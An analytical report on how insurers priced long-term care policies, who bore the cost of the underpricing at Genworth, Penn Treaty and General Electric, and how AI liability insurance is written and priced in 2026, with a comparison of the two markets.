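In the experiment, people were more willing to pay if they found the letter clear, scored well on financial knowledge or expected to need care. They were also more willing if the researchers told them to assume an earlier increase. Rourke and colleagues attribute this to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to keep paying for something because one has already paid for it. That may explain the questionnaire answers, but real policyholders who have been through several increases also have a good reason to pay, because they are older and closer to a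 claim.

How a state spreads out an increase affects when policyholders respond. In Nelson's block, some states approved the whole increase in steps, all disclosed in the first letter. In those states, 18.9 percent of policyholders changed their cover at the first step and 10.4 percent at the second. Other states approved only part of the increase, and the insurer requested the rest later. There, the figures were 16.0 and 14.1 percent. The totals were fairly close, at 30.7 and 27.5 percent.

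Nelson concludes that policyholders do better when they know the full increase from the start, because those who will eventually cut their benefits can stop paying for them sooner. This supports Andersen's view that letters should disclose planned increases. But delay has some value, because someone who needs care before the second letter arrives still has full benefits, and at 85 that is a real possibility.

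### Whether healthier people leave first

If the policyholders who leave after a premium increase are healthier than average, the remaining group becomes more expensive to insure. Suppose 100 policyholders have an average expected claim of $60,000 and ten of them leave. If those ten had expected claims of $40,000, the average for the other 90 rises to about $62,200. If they were frailer, with expected claims of $80,000, it falls to about $57,800.

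Actuaries have generally expected healthier policyholders to be the ones who leave after a rate increase. ThinkAdvisor (2016) reported a panel's warning that healthier people might be the ones to lapse or reduce their benefits. Insurers have been slower to build this effect into their forecasts. ThinkAdvisor (2019) described a survey of 23 insurers and reinsurers in which only 27 percent allowed for it when they tested their reserves. In the 2025 survey, insurers allowed for it in about half of the recent rate requests. In two-thirds of those, they assumed that the effect was permanent, and in the rest they assumed that it wore off because people cannot foresee their health far ahead.

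Evidence on how policyholders actually behaved is limited and mixed. Browne's 2006 study of industry data, cited by Friedberg and colleagues, found that people who lapsed after a premium increase were less likely to go into care, as the actuaries expected. Most other research covers lapses for any reason, and much of it finds the opposite.

Konetzka and Luo (2011) studied 3,974 people with private cover and found that those who let their policies lapse were generally poorer, less educated and less healthy. Basu found that people who dropped their policies were later more likely to use a nursing home than similar people who kept them. Friedberg and colleagues point to cognitive decline as a cause, estimating that lapses would have been 17 percent lower if everyone with a low cognitive score had scored at the median. Some of the people who most needed the insurance seem to have lost it because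 they could no longer manage their affairs.

The Center for Retirement Research found that people at the 75th percentile of income were 4.2 percentage points less likely to let their policies lapse than people at the 25th.

In the survey behind several of these studies, interviewers added a clarifying question in 2002 and found that 23 percent of those who had said they held a long-term care policy meant their ordinary health insurance. Konetzka and Luo used answers from 1996 to 2006, so this confusion may have affected part of their sample. Friedberg and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring lapses from 2002 on, and still found that people with cognitive impairment were more likely to let their policies lapse.

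The two sets of findings may be compatible. A person with early dementia may miss a payment without deciding to drop the cover, while a healthy 70-year-old facing a 60 percent increase may decide that the cover is no longer worth it. Insurers setting a new premium need to know how healthy policyholders will respond to it, and there is little evidence on this beyond Browne's study.

An insurer with an underpriced block usually gains when policyholders leave, whether they are more or less likely than average to claim. In the ten-year example, the average holder's future claims are worth $33,500 and future premiums $16,060. Even someone half as likely as average to claim would cost the insurer slightly more than they would pay. Insurers therefore have a reason to welcome departures and benefit cuts, which gives regulators a reason to check what policyholders get in exchange. The multistate team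 now reviews whether reduced benefit options give reasonable value.

### Genworth

Genworth's *Form 10-K* for 2025 estimates that the premium increases and benefit reductions approved from 2012 through 2025 are worth about $34.5 billion to the company in present value. This figure combines the extra premiums with the claims Genworth will not have to pay because policyholders accepted less cover. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, regulators approved $100 million of additional premium.

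The old policies still lose money. Genworth reported an adjusted operating loss of $159 million on long-term care insurance for that quarter, up from $104 million a year earlier. Worse results than forecast, mainly from higher claims and fewer terminations, cost $124 million before tax, and revised assumptions cost another $47 million. Genworth's chief executive once said that older policies needed increases of 50 percent on average to break even, according to an article republished by United Policyholders, a consumer group. After more than a decade of increases, the company still calls them its most effective tool for keeping the old business self-supporting.

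Genworth's long-term care business lost $84 million before tax in the quarter under the accounting rules that state regulators use. Life insurance and annuities made up for the loss, and Genworth's older insurance companies together earned $71 million for the year. Their capital was about three times the level at which an insurer has to give regulators a plan for restoring it, so although they are under strain, they are not close to failure.

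In October 2025 Genworth stopped selling long-term care policies through its older insurance companies and began selling them through a new subsidiary, CareScout Insurance. Genworth describes the new policy's assumptions as conservative and meant to reduce the need for later premium increases. It put $85 million into CareScout Insurance that year. It puts no capital into the older companies, which have to pay claims from their own capital and reserves, with help from further premium increases.

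The parent spent $828 million buying back its own shares between May 2022 and February 2026, helped by money from its profitable mortgage insurer. A parent company generally has no duty to pay its subsidiaries' claims, and the whole sum would have replaced only 2.4 percent of the $34.5 billion, though a policyholder who has just received another increase might well resent the buybacks.

In the Skochin case, which began in 2019, policyholders sued Genworth, alleging that it had failed to disclose further large premium increases that it already planned. They accepted that Genworth could raise premiums, but argued that they would have made different choices had they known. Under a settlement that a federal court in Virginia approved in 2020, Genworth had to disclose its plans and offer new ways to reduce cover, some of them with cash payments. It later settled two similar cases, Halcom and Haney.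 None of the settlements reversed an increase. The settlements may have helped Genworth's finances, because reducing cover also lowers future claims.

### When an insurer runs short

Inadequate premiums have led to a few insolvencies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. In the best-known case, a Pennsylvania court in March 2017 ordered the liquidation of Penn Treaty Network America and an affiliate, which had about 76,000 policyholders.

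State guaranty funds, which are associations of insurers, took over the policies. They pay a failed member's claims up to a limit, commonly $300,000 for long-term care, and bill the surviving insurers for the cost. A policyholder with an unlimited benefit period who needs $450,000 of care could be left with a claim for $150,000 against the failed company's remaining assets. The funds can also seek further premium increases on the policies they take over.

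State laws generally classed long-term care insurance as health insurance, so health insurers that had never sold it paid much of the cost of Penn Treaty's insolvency. The NAIC then revised its model law to divide such costs between life and health insurers. Many states let insurers deduct part of what they pay from their state taxes, which passes some of the cost to taxpayers.

In January 2020 a court put the Senior Health Insurance Company of Pennsylvania into rehabilitation, a supervised attempt to repair an insurer's finances. In August 2021 the court approved a plan that made policyholders choose between higher premiums and lower benefits. Guaranty funds generally pay only after a court orders liquidation, so the plan put the first losses on policyholders. Regulators in several other states objected because the plan bypassed their own power to approve premiums.

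Shareholders paid at General Electric, which in January 2018 announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would add about $15 billion to its insurance reserves over seven years. Much of this business was reinsurance, under which General Electric had agreed to cover claims on other companies' policies, including Brighthouse's. General Electric's subsidiary Union Fidelity answered the 2025 survey in Brighthouse's place, as the "primary risk taker". Some of the extra premiums Brighthouse's customers pay may therefore benefit a company they have never dealt with.

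General Electric had other large businesses to draw on, while Penn Treaty had little besides its long-term care policies. That difference probably affected whether policyholders kept their full cover as much as the quality of the original forecasts did.

### The federal employees' program

The Federal Long Term Care Insurance Program covers federal workers, retirees and some of their relatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) oversees it, and John Hancock provides the insurance. In 2022 John Hancock warned that the premiums were unsustainable and that it would probably have to seek large increases, according to FedSmith's *Why OPM is Suspending FLTCIP Applications* (2022). OPM stopped taking new applications that December, initially for two years. People already in the program kept their cover but could no longer apply for more.

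The program's notice, FLTCIP (2024), announced two more years of suspension. The law requires the program's premiums to reasonably and equitably reflect the cost of the benefits, and the agency said that volatile care costs and a diminished insurance market made such premiums hard to set. Federal News Network's *Federal long-term care insurance program to remain suspended for another two years* (2026) reports that the agency extended the suspension again in November 2026, which will bring the total to six years.

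Private insurers in the 1990s, by contrast, kept selling on untested assumptions. Closing the program protects people from buying at a price that neither the agency nor the insurer trusts. But existing members remain exposed to increases, and younger workers have to look for cover in a market with about a dozen sellers. Even with more than 40 years of claims data, a large buyer and an experienced insurer still cannot agree on a price because future costs are too uncertain.

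### Who paid

The cost of underpricing fell on several groups, but the available figures measure different things and do not add up to a total:

| Who paid | How | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Higher premiums, smaller benefits, forfeited policies | About $34.5 billion at Genworth, part of it still to come |
| Shareholders | Reserve charges and added capital | About $15 billion in added reserves at General Electric |
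| Other insurers | Guaranty fund bills, chiefly for Penn Treaty | No industry total |
| Taxpayers | Tax deductions for guaranty fund bills; Medicaid for people who dropped or cut their cover | Unknown |

At Genworth, policyholders clearly bore most of the cost, and it is hard to see how shareholders could have borne it instead. Outside investors' shares in the company were worth about $3.1 billion in June 2025, a small fraction of the $34.5 billion. Without the increases, the older insurance companies would very probably have failed. Policyholders would then have received benefits only up to guaranty fund limits, and other insurers and taxpayers would have paid much of the remaining cost.

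But part of the $34.5 billion is not a loss to policyholders, because they would have paid it from the beginning if insurers had forecast the cost of the cover correctly. At a 6 percent discount rate, someone who pays $784 a year for ten years and $2,058 a year for the next ten pays about 9 percent less over the 20 years than someone who pays the correct $1,356 a year throughout. By that measure, the insurer bears the cost of its forecasting error.

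This average leaves out the people hurt most. Some would never have bought the policy at $1,356 and could have saved the money instead. Others paid for 10 or 20 years, could not afford the new premium, and gave up cover shortly before they would have needed it. By contrast, people who bought early and claimed before the increases began got their care for much less than it cost.

The cost to taxpayers is the least certain. Friedberg and colleagues list Medicaid spending among the costs of unintended lapses, but some people who lapsed would have ended up on Medicaid even if they had kept their policies, for example after using up a three-year benefit.

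Much of the cost of long-term care claims is still to come. Insurers paid about $16 billion in claims in 2023, according to the consumer representatives' report to the NAIC. The report cites a Milliman forecast that annual claims will rise to a peak of $42 billion in 2041.

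## How AI liability cover is written and priced in 2026

Long-term care insurers have more than 40 years of claims to learn from, while insurers of AI liability have very few claims. For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND read the policy forms that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI and some expressly cover it, but the largest group has policies that don't mention it (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, 2026). A company may take different positions in different kinds of insurance.

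### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers call it "silent AI" when a policy covers AI risks without mentioning them. Suppose a doctor relies on a faulty AI summary and harms a patient. If the hospital's liability policy covers negligent care and has no AI exclusion, the insurer may well have to pay, even though its price didn't account for this risk. RAND concluded that when a policy doesn't mention AI, cover is possible but a dispute is more likely.

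The policy that pays depends largely on what the claimant alleges. *The End of 'Silent AI'*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that a claim that a hiring tool discriminated would probably fall under employment practices cover. A claim over defective software would probably fall under technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, which is professional liability insurance for technology firms. If employees upload confidential data to a chatbot, the cyber policy may apply. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four loss scenarios: a payment fraud that uses a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies, but Hinton notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) that they did not specify which.

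AI losses are hard to count because they fall under so many headings. Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026) reports that businesses rank AI second among their risks in Allianz's annual survey, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in the insurer's claims data. Allianz says that most insurers cannot yet track AI's part in a claim and that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". The first point is convincing, but the second is a guess, since the recorded count would also be low if AI had caused few losses so far.

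The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Unpriced exposure is difficult to measure, and AIUC, which sells AI cover, gains if the figure alarms insurers. Still, the general picture fits RAND's findings.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are less worried. They point out that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning AI, which is known as silent cover. They predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. But insurers can end silent cover at the next renewal, and some have begun to.

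### The exclusions of January 2026

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability policies rest. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or amendments to a policy, that exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own summary of them:

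| Endorsement | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some kinds of copyright infringement in advertisements. Products and completed operations cover applies to harm from goods after a firm has sold them or from work after it has finished. A shop whose chatbot defames a customer would lose its cover for the claim under either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48. If the chatbot's advice leads to an injury, CG 40 47 would remove the cover but CG 40 48 would not. Neither endorsement makes much difference to a customer's purely financial loss, which general liability insurance seldom covers.

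The definition of generative AI is broad, covering any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI*). Lyons gives the example of a camera system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Courts will have to settle questions such as whether a system that only accepts or rejects parts creates a "response".

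ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers use the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers are filing to use them. An insurer that files gets permission to attach the exclusion but can still choose which customers to apply it to, if any.

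Some insurers have gone much further. Berkley filed an exclusion for any use, development or deployment of AI, and even for statements about it. If an executive exaggerated what the company's AI could do and shareholders sued, the policy would not pay. Fenwick describes similar "absolute" exclusions in policies for directors, employment practices and managers of benefit plans. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, though cyber policies were not meant to pay for everything that goes wrong with an AI system's output.

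John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by finding cover for clients, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes the stronger claim that insurers have become the main regulators of AI use in the United States by withdrawing cover. That seems premature because the largest group of policies still contains no AI exclusion.

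### Who sells affirmative cover

Few firms expressly insure AI liability. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, describes most of them and calls their total premium "immaterial". Several are start-ups that sell and underwrite policies on behalf of an established insurer, which pays the claims.

| Seller | Main cover | How it judges the risk | Terms |
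|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI model that falls below an agreed accuracy or produces discriminatory results | The model's performance against the agreed threshold | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | AI liability as a separate policy | Experience from more than 500 evaluations of AI systems | Limit of up to $25 million per organization |
| AIUC | AI systems that it has certified | Thousands of simulated attacks on the system | Beazley is the insurer |
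| Testudo | Liability from generative AI | Records of AI lawsuits | Claims-made |

The source for Armilla's limit is Insure Your Agent's online buyers' guide, *Does my business insurance cover AI errors*, which is weaker evidence than a policy wording. The same guide reports that HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched AI liability cover for small and medium businesses in March 2026 and sells it through other insurers. The source for the claims-made trigger is Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

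Other insurers add AI cover to an existing policy. AXA XL's endorsement is for firms that build their own AI applications. It covers poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data, and violations of the European Union's AI Act. Coalition, a cyber insurer, covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Its endorsement does not cover a chatbot's bad advice.

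Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map these differences in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently marked whether each item covered each threat, excluded it or left it unclear. They found that insurers specialize. Munich Re emphasizes declining model performance, Armilla emphasizes wrong answers and broader liability, and Coalition emphasizes deepfakes. But the study counted a threat as covered if a seller's public description named it. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on cover, because a product page can describe more cover than the contract provides.

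Sellers of AI liability cover publish little about its price. Technology firms can also buy ordinary E&O insurance with an AI endorsement from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, the premium depends on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll software firm.

### How long an insurer stays exposed

AI cover seems to be sold for one year at a time, as liability insurance usually is, but a one-year policy can leave an insurer with obligations for much longer.

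Occurrence policies, the usual form of general liability insurance, stay open to claims the longest after they expire. Suppose a manufacturer's 2025 policy has no AI exclusion, and its insurer adds CG 40 47 in 2027. If the manufacturer's AI system injured someone in 2025 and that person sues in 2029, the 2025 policy still applies, without the exclusion. The new exclusions therefore limit exposure under future policies but don't remove the silent cover that insurers have already sold.

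Claims-made cover, such as Testudo's, gives the insurer's exposure a clearer end date. A firm that stops buying the cover at the end of 2027 might buy a three-year extended reporting period, which would cover claims made through 2030 for acts before the end of 2027. The insurer prices that extension before it sees the claims, but the extension doesn't cover later acts.

A performance guarantee can also last several years if the insurer matches it to the contract it supports. A software company might promise a hospital that its model will read scans with 95 percent accuracy for three years, and insure that promise for the whole term. If the model deteriorates in the first year, the insurer has to keep paying claims for two more years at the original premium. But it knows in advance what will trigger a payment, because the contract specifies the accuracy and how to measure it, whereas a liability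 insurer has to wait for a court or a settlement to determine what the harm cost.

None of these arrangements is guaranteed renewable, nor is any AI liability policy described in Hinton's account of the RAND study or in Insurance Thought Leadership's survey of sellers. RAND also found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers submit their policy forms to state regulators. Standalone policies are instead sold in the surplus lines market, where insurers are largely free to set their own terms. A surplus lines insurer could have promised guaranteed renewal in a private contract, but no state regulator would review its later premium increases, so the buyer would lack the main protection that long-term care policyholders have.

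### Setting a price with little loss history

An underwriter still needs an estimate of claims. One method is to list the ways in which a customer's AI system could cause a loss and ask experts how likely and how costly each would be. Suppose a business wants a $5 million limit, and the experts give these answers:

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Cost to the insurer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
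| Wrong advice causes a customer's financial loss | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| A hiring tool leads to a discrimination lawsuit | 0.5% | $2 million | $10,000 |
| A faulty output leads to a severe injury | 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000 |

The expected cost is $19,000. If the insurer wants claims to equal 60 percent of premiums, it charges about $31,700. But nobody has enough data to distinguish a 0.5 percent chance of a discrimination lawsuit from a 1.5 percent chance. At 1.5 percent, the premium would be $65,000.

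Underwriters can narrow the range by borrowing from older kinds of insurance. Technology E&O is one starting point, but a price based on revenue and headcount misses much of the risk. Two firms of the same size would pay the same premium even if one lets an AI agent approve $50,000 payments alone and the other has an employee check each one.

Cyber insurance is the other common comparison. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents by the kinds of loss that AI agents might also cause, such as exposed secrets or disrupted operations. All but one fitted at least one category. The paper does not estimate how often AI agents will produce claims, because cyber records show which kinds of loss are possible but not how often a different technology would cause them. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, notes that an AI system can cause harm with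 no attacker involved, while working exactly as its makers designed it. Long-term care insurers also relied on data from other products, and the lapse rates they borrowed were far too high.

Some sellers study lawsuits instead. Testudo bases its underwriting on them, and Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) describes a lawsuit database that supplements the company's tests. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025) reports that Testudo found a median settlement of $4 million in AI lawsuits. That figure is of limited use for pricing because it leaves out suits that claimants lost or dropped, and a median doesn't show how large the worst cases are. An insurer also has to know how many of its customers will be sued.

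Most underwriters of AI cover rely on a customer's governance to judge its risk, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. They ask who approves a new AI system and whether people check its work. Proeve doubts that this is enough, because cyber insurers tried the same approach for years. Applicants said they used multi-factor authentication, but Proeve estimates that half had not set it up properly. Insurers began to verify the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

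### Whether tests can replace claims history

AIUC tests an AI system with simulated attacks before certifying and insuring it. Its first public customer was the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. However, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, published by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in June 2026, argues that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

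Gallagher Re's main complaint is that benchmarks score a model on fixed tasks. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re thinks they do not fully capture how a model handles ambiguous material. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarizes the problem as a focus on measured performance over behavior in real conditions. A separate study by the Willis Research Network and Rutgers Business School assessed eight leading AI assistants on six qualities, including consistency, privacy and fairness. It found that high accuracy did not guarantee trustworthiness, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

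Even a realistic test would not give an underwriter enough information to set a price. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in two of every 10,000 test tasks and a customer gives it a million tasks a year. That implies 200 errors a year. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim of $50,000, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If one in 100 does, it is $100,000. The test score is the same in both cases, but the share of errors that lead to claims depends on how quickly staff catch mistakes and whether the people affected sue. Insurance Thought Leadership calls for a validated link between test results and the frequency and cost of losses, and Proeve has seen no public demonstration of one.

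Some models are also closed to outside testers. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners. Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock argued that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced", as quoted in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Insurers could still charge extra for the uncertainty, but Pocock expects this would raise costs for everyone.

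Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue for tests in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout works for AIUC, which sells certification and insurance, so the company would profit if insurers accepted the argument. The other contributors include researchers at RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim.

Trout and colleagues argue that claims history is a weak basis for pricing AI liability. The length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. A lawsuit that settles two years after an error would therefore concern agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as those then on sale. If insurers waited for claims to accumulate, as they usually do with a new risk, their prices would fit agents that customers no longer use. Trout and colleagues propose using performance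 tests as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers use penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a customer's network. Insurers would repeat the tests regularly and adjust the premium for the system's safeguards.

AI changes quickly, which makes test results go out of date as well as old claims. An AI provider may update a model a month after the insurer tested it, and the customer may give it new tasks. Repeated testing helps, but it may cost more than a small policy justifies.

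Tests seem much better at ranking customers than at setting overall premium levels. An agent that fails four times as often as another in the same realistic test should probably cost more to insure, even if nobody knows the right price for either. Ranking is valuable because firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident tend to be more interested in cover, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. An insurer that charges everyone the same would attract too many of these firms. But if every agent causes twice as many claims as insurers predict from its test score, every premium will be too low even if the ranking is perfect, and insurers can learn this only from actual claims.

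Insurance Thought Leadership objects that an evaluation is not independent if the evaluator is also the insurer. But an insurer that pays the claims loses money when its tests are too lenient. A start-up that certifies systems and earns a commission while another company pays the claims has less to lose, unless it shares in the losses.

### The first loss data

RAND's study is the broadest public look so far at what has gone wrong. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits that involved generative AI, drawn from the AI Incident Database and the Database of AI Litigation.

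Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84 percent), while plaintiffs in 150 of the lawsuits (60 percent) allege that developers infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. RAND traced the incidents and lawsuits to six causes: model error, weak security, misuse of information or copyrighted work, violations of personal rights, deliberate fraud, and bad management.

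Neither the incidents nor the lawsuits are a claims history. Criminals make many of the deepfakes, so those incidents help an insurer more with fraud cover than with estimating what a business will owe for its own AI system's mistakes. Copyright suits against model developers are little help in pricing cover for a hospital. Without deepfakes and copyright suits, 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits remain. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that businesses that only use AI barely appear in the data, although they are the most numerous potential buyers.

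The counts also don't account for how much AI is used. If incidents double while use triples, each use has become safer on average, but the counts show only the increase in incidents. Incidents that a business settles quietly with a customer may never appear in either collection, and RAND cautions that not all the incidents have been confirmed.

Other counts of lawsuits differ widely. Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report written with MIT and Testudo, which sells cover against such suits, puts the number of US generative AI suits above 700, with a rise of 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance. That is nearly three times RAND's total. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counted 42 new AI suits in the second quarter of 2026, up 35 percent from the first. Different definitions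 probably explain much of the variation, but underwriters who estimated claim frequency from different lists could still arrive at very different premiums.

More suits against ordinary businesses may be coming. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026), a law firm's survey, finds that plaintiffs increasingly target the organizations that use AI tools rather than the developers. In an early example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what its chatbot had told a customer. Insurers of lawyers also report rising losses as the profession adopts AI (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). These claims may not yet have reached the public databases in large numbers.

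### How quickly a large liability can form

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for using pirated copies of about half a million books to train its AI, S&P Global reports. They had filed the suit little more than a year earlier. The payment is a modest sum per infringement, about $3,000 a book, but the total is large because so many books were involved.

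Lawsuits over injuries from the use of AI are another major category of claim, and S&P Global reports that OpenAI is facing several. Trout and colleagues see the worst incidents becoming more severe, from refund policies that a chatbot made up in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. An insurer that had based its prices on claims over made-up refund policies would have had about three years to prepare for wrongful death claims.

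Cover for a liability as large as Anthropic's is scarce. Armilla's reported limit of $25 million would have paid one-sixtieth of Anthropic's settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's own insurance did not pay all of it. The company's share prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) and warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. For losses of that size, Trout and colleagues propose government backing and a mutual insurer for AI developers.

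## Where the comparison with AI liability holds and where it fails

Insurers had to price both long-term care and AI liability policies before they knew what claims would cost, so the long-term care record is a good guide to how such prices go wrong. It is much less useful for predicting who pays for the mistake, because an AI liability policy usually runs for one year and a long-term care policy runs for life.

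### Where the two markets are alike

In both markets, claims data arrive late. None of the AI products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published record of how its claims developed over time, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling coverage for less than two policy years. Liability insurers with decades of data also misjudge claims from recent years. Everest's US companies added $1.23 billion in 2024 to their reserves for one broad class of occurrence policies, and S&P Global (2025) reports that about $970 million of it was for the three most recent years.

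Long-term care insurers had little useful claims data for 20 to 25 years. An AI insurer may find out within about five years whether its price was right, but by then its customers will be using very different systems.

A wrong estimate also affects every policy at once, as it did in long-term care when insurers overestimated how many policyholders would lapse, and selling more policies increases the loss. A change in the law can have the same effect. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeals court ruling could raise the expected cost of many unrelated policies, and they partly blame unforeseen changes in legal doctrine for the near-collapse of the US liability insurance market in the 1980s.

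Insurers can also compete on price before losses appear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics cite cases of insurers underpricing to win market share. In AI liability, the strongest competition may come from silent cover, where a firm's existing policy covers AI losses at no extra charge. A firm with such cover has little reason to pay for a separate policy.

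Cyber insurers keep cutting prices even though they can see their losses rising. US cyber prices fell for eight quarters in a row through March 2026, while claims reached 53 percent of premiums in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Christopher Graham of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told Reinsurance News that ransomware losses during the pandemic had raised prices immediately, but that this time prices were still falling. AI insurers can't yet see most of their losses, so they have even less reason to avoid cutting prices.

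Buyers' expectations are harder to compare. Businesses renew every year, often through a broker, and know that premiums change. But many had only recently bought cyber insurance when prices jumped in 2021. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021) reports that the share of one global broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26 percent in 2016 to 47 percent in 2020.

With AI, policyholders may be surprised by an exclusion rather than a higher premium. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. When long-term care insurers asked for higher premiums, regulators usually approved an increase but cut the requested amount by almost half on average.

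### Recovering a past loss from 200 firms

Suppose an insurer sells occurrence cover to 200 firms. Each claim costs $1 million, and the insurer expects 1 percent of the firms to have a claim each year. Leaving out expenses and interest, it charges each firm $10,000 a year, or $2 million in total. But the true rate is 3 percent, so the firms have six claims a year, which cost $6 million, and premiums fall $4 million short each year.

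If people sued immediately, the insurer would probably notice its error in the first year, because at a true claim rate of 3 percent it would have only about a 6 percent chance of seeing two claims or fewer. But if lawsuits take years to arrive, it may not discover the error for five years, when the shortfall has reached $20 million.

Suppose the cover is guaranteed renewable and the insurer tries to recover the $20 million over the next five years. Each firm must pay $30,000 for its own current risk and another $20,000 toward the old losses. A new insurer has no old losses to recover, so it can charge $30,000.

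| Firms that stay | Payment toward old losses | Total annual premium | Rival's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $40,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 50 | $80,000 | $110,000 | $30,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $230,000 | $30,000 |

Each firm that drops its AI liability coverage raises the price for the firms that remain. Long-term care regulators call this the shrinking-block problem, but a block of business customers could shrink in one or two renewal seasons instead of over decades.

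The firms most likely to stay are those that other insurers don't want, such as a company that has just had a serious AI failure. If the 100 firms that leave have a claim rate of 2 percent, the other 100 must have a rate of 4 percent. Their premium would then be $80,000, not $70,000.

Even after a large premium increase, a long-term care policyholder can pay much less by keeping the old policy than by buying a new one, because the early premiums have built a fund that the holder would forfeit by leaving. An AI liability policy has no such fund, since each year's premium pays for that year's risk.

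An insurer can therefore recover past losses only from customers who cannot leave, or who would lose more by leaving than by paying the surcharge. If each of the 200 firms would pay up to $5,000 a year to avoid finding a new insurer and repeating the tests, the insurer can add at most $5,000 to each premium. That brings in $1 million a year when it needs $4 million.

Under ordinary annual policies, the insurer has no contractual right to recover the old losses from its customers. It raises the premium to $30,000 in the sixth year and pays whatever part of the $20 million reinsurers do not cover out of its own capital. If the capital runs out, the insured firms and the people they harmed may go unpaid. Leung and colleagues note that several AI products are surplus lines policies. State guaranty funds, which took over Penn Treaty's long-term care policies after the insurer failed, generally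 do not cover surplus lines.

### How far a retroactive date ties a firm to its insurer

Claims-made cover complicates leaving. Suppose every lawsuit arrives three years after the error that caused it. At the end of the fifth year, nobody has yet sued over errors made in years three, four and five. Those errors are expected to produce $90,000 in claims per firm (three years × 3 percent × $1 million).

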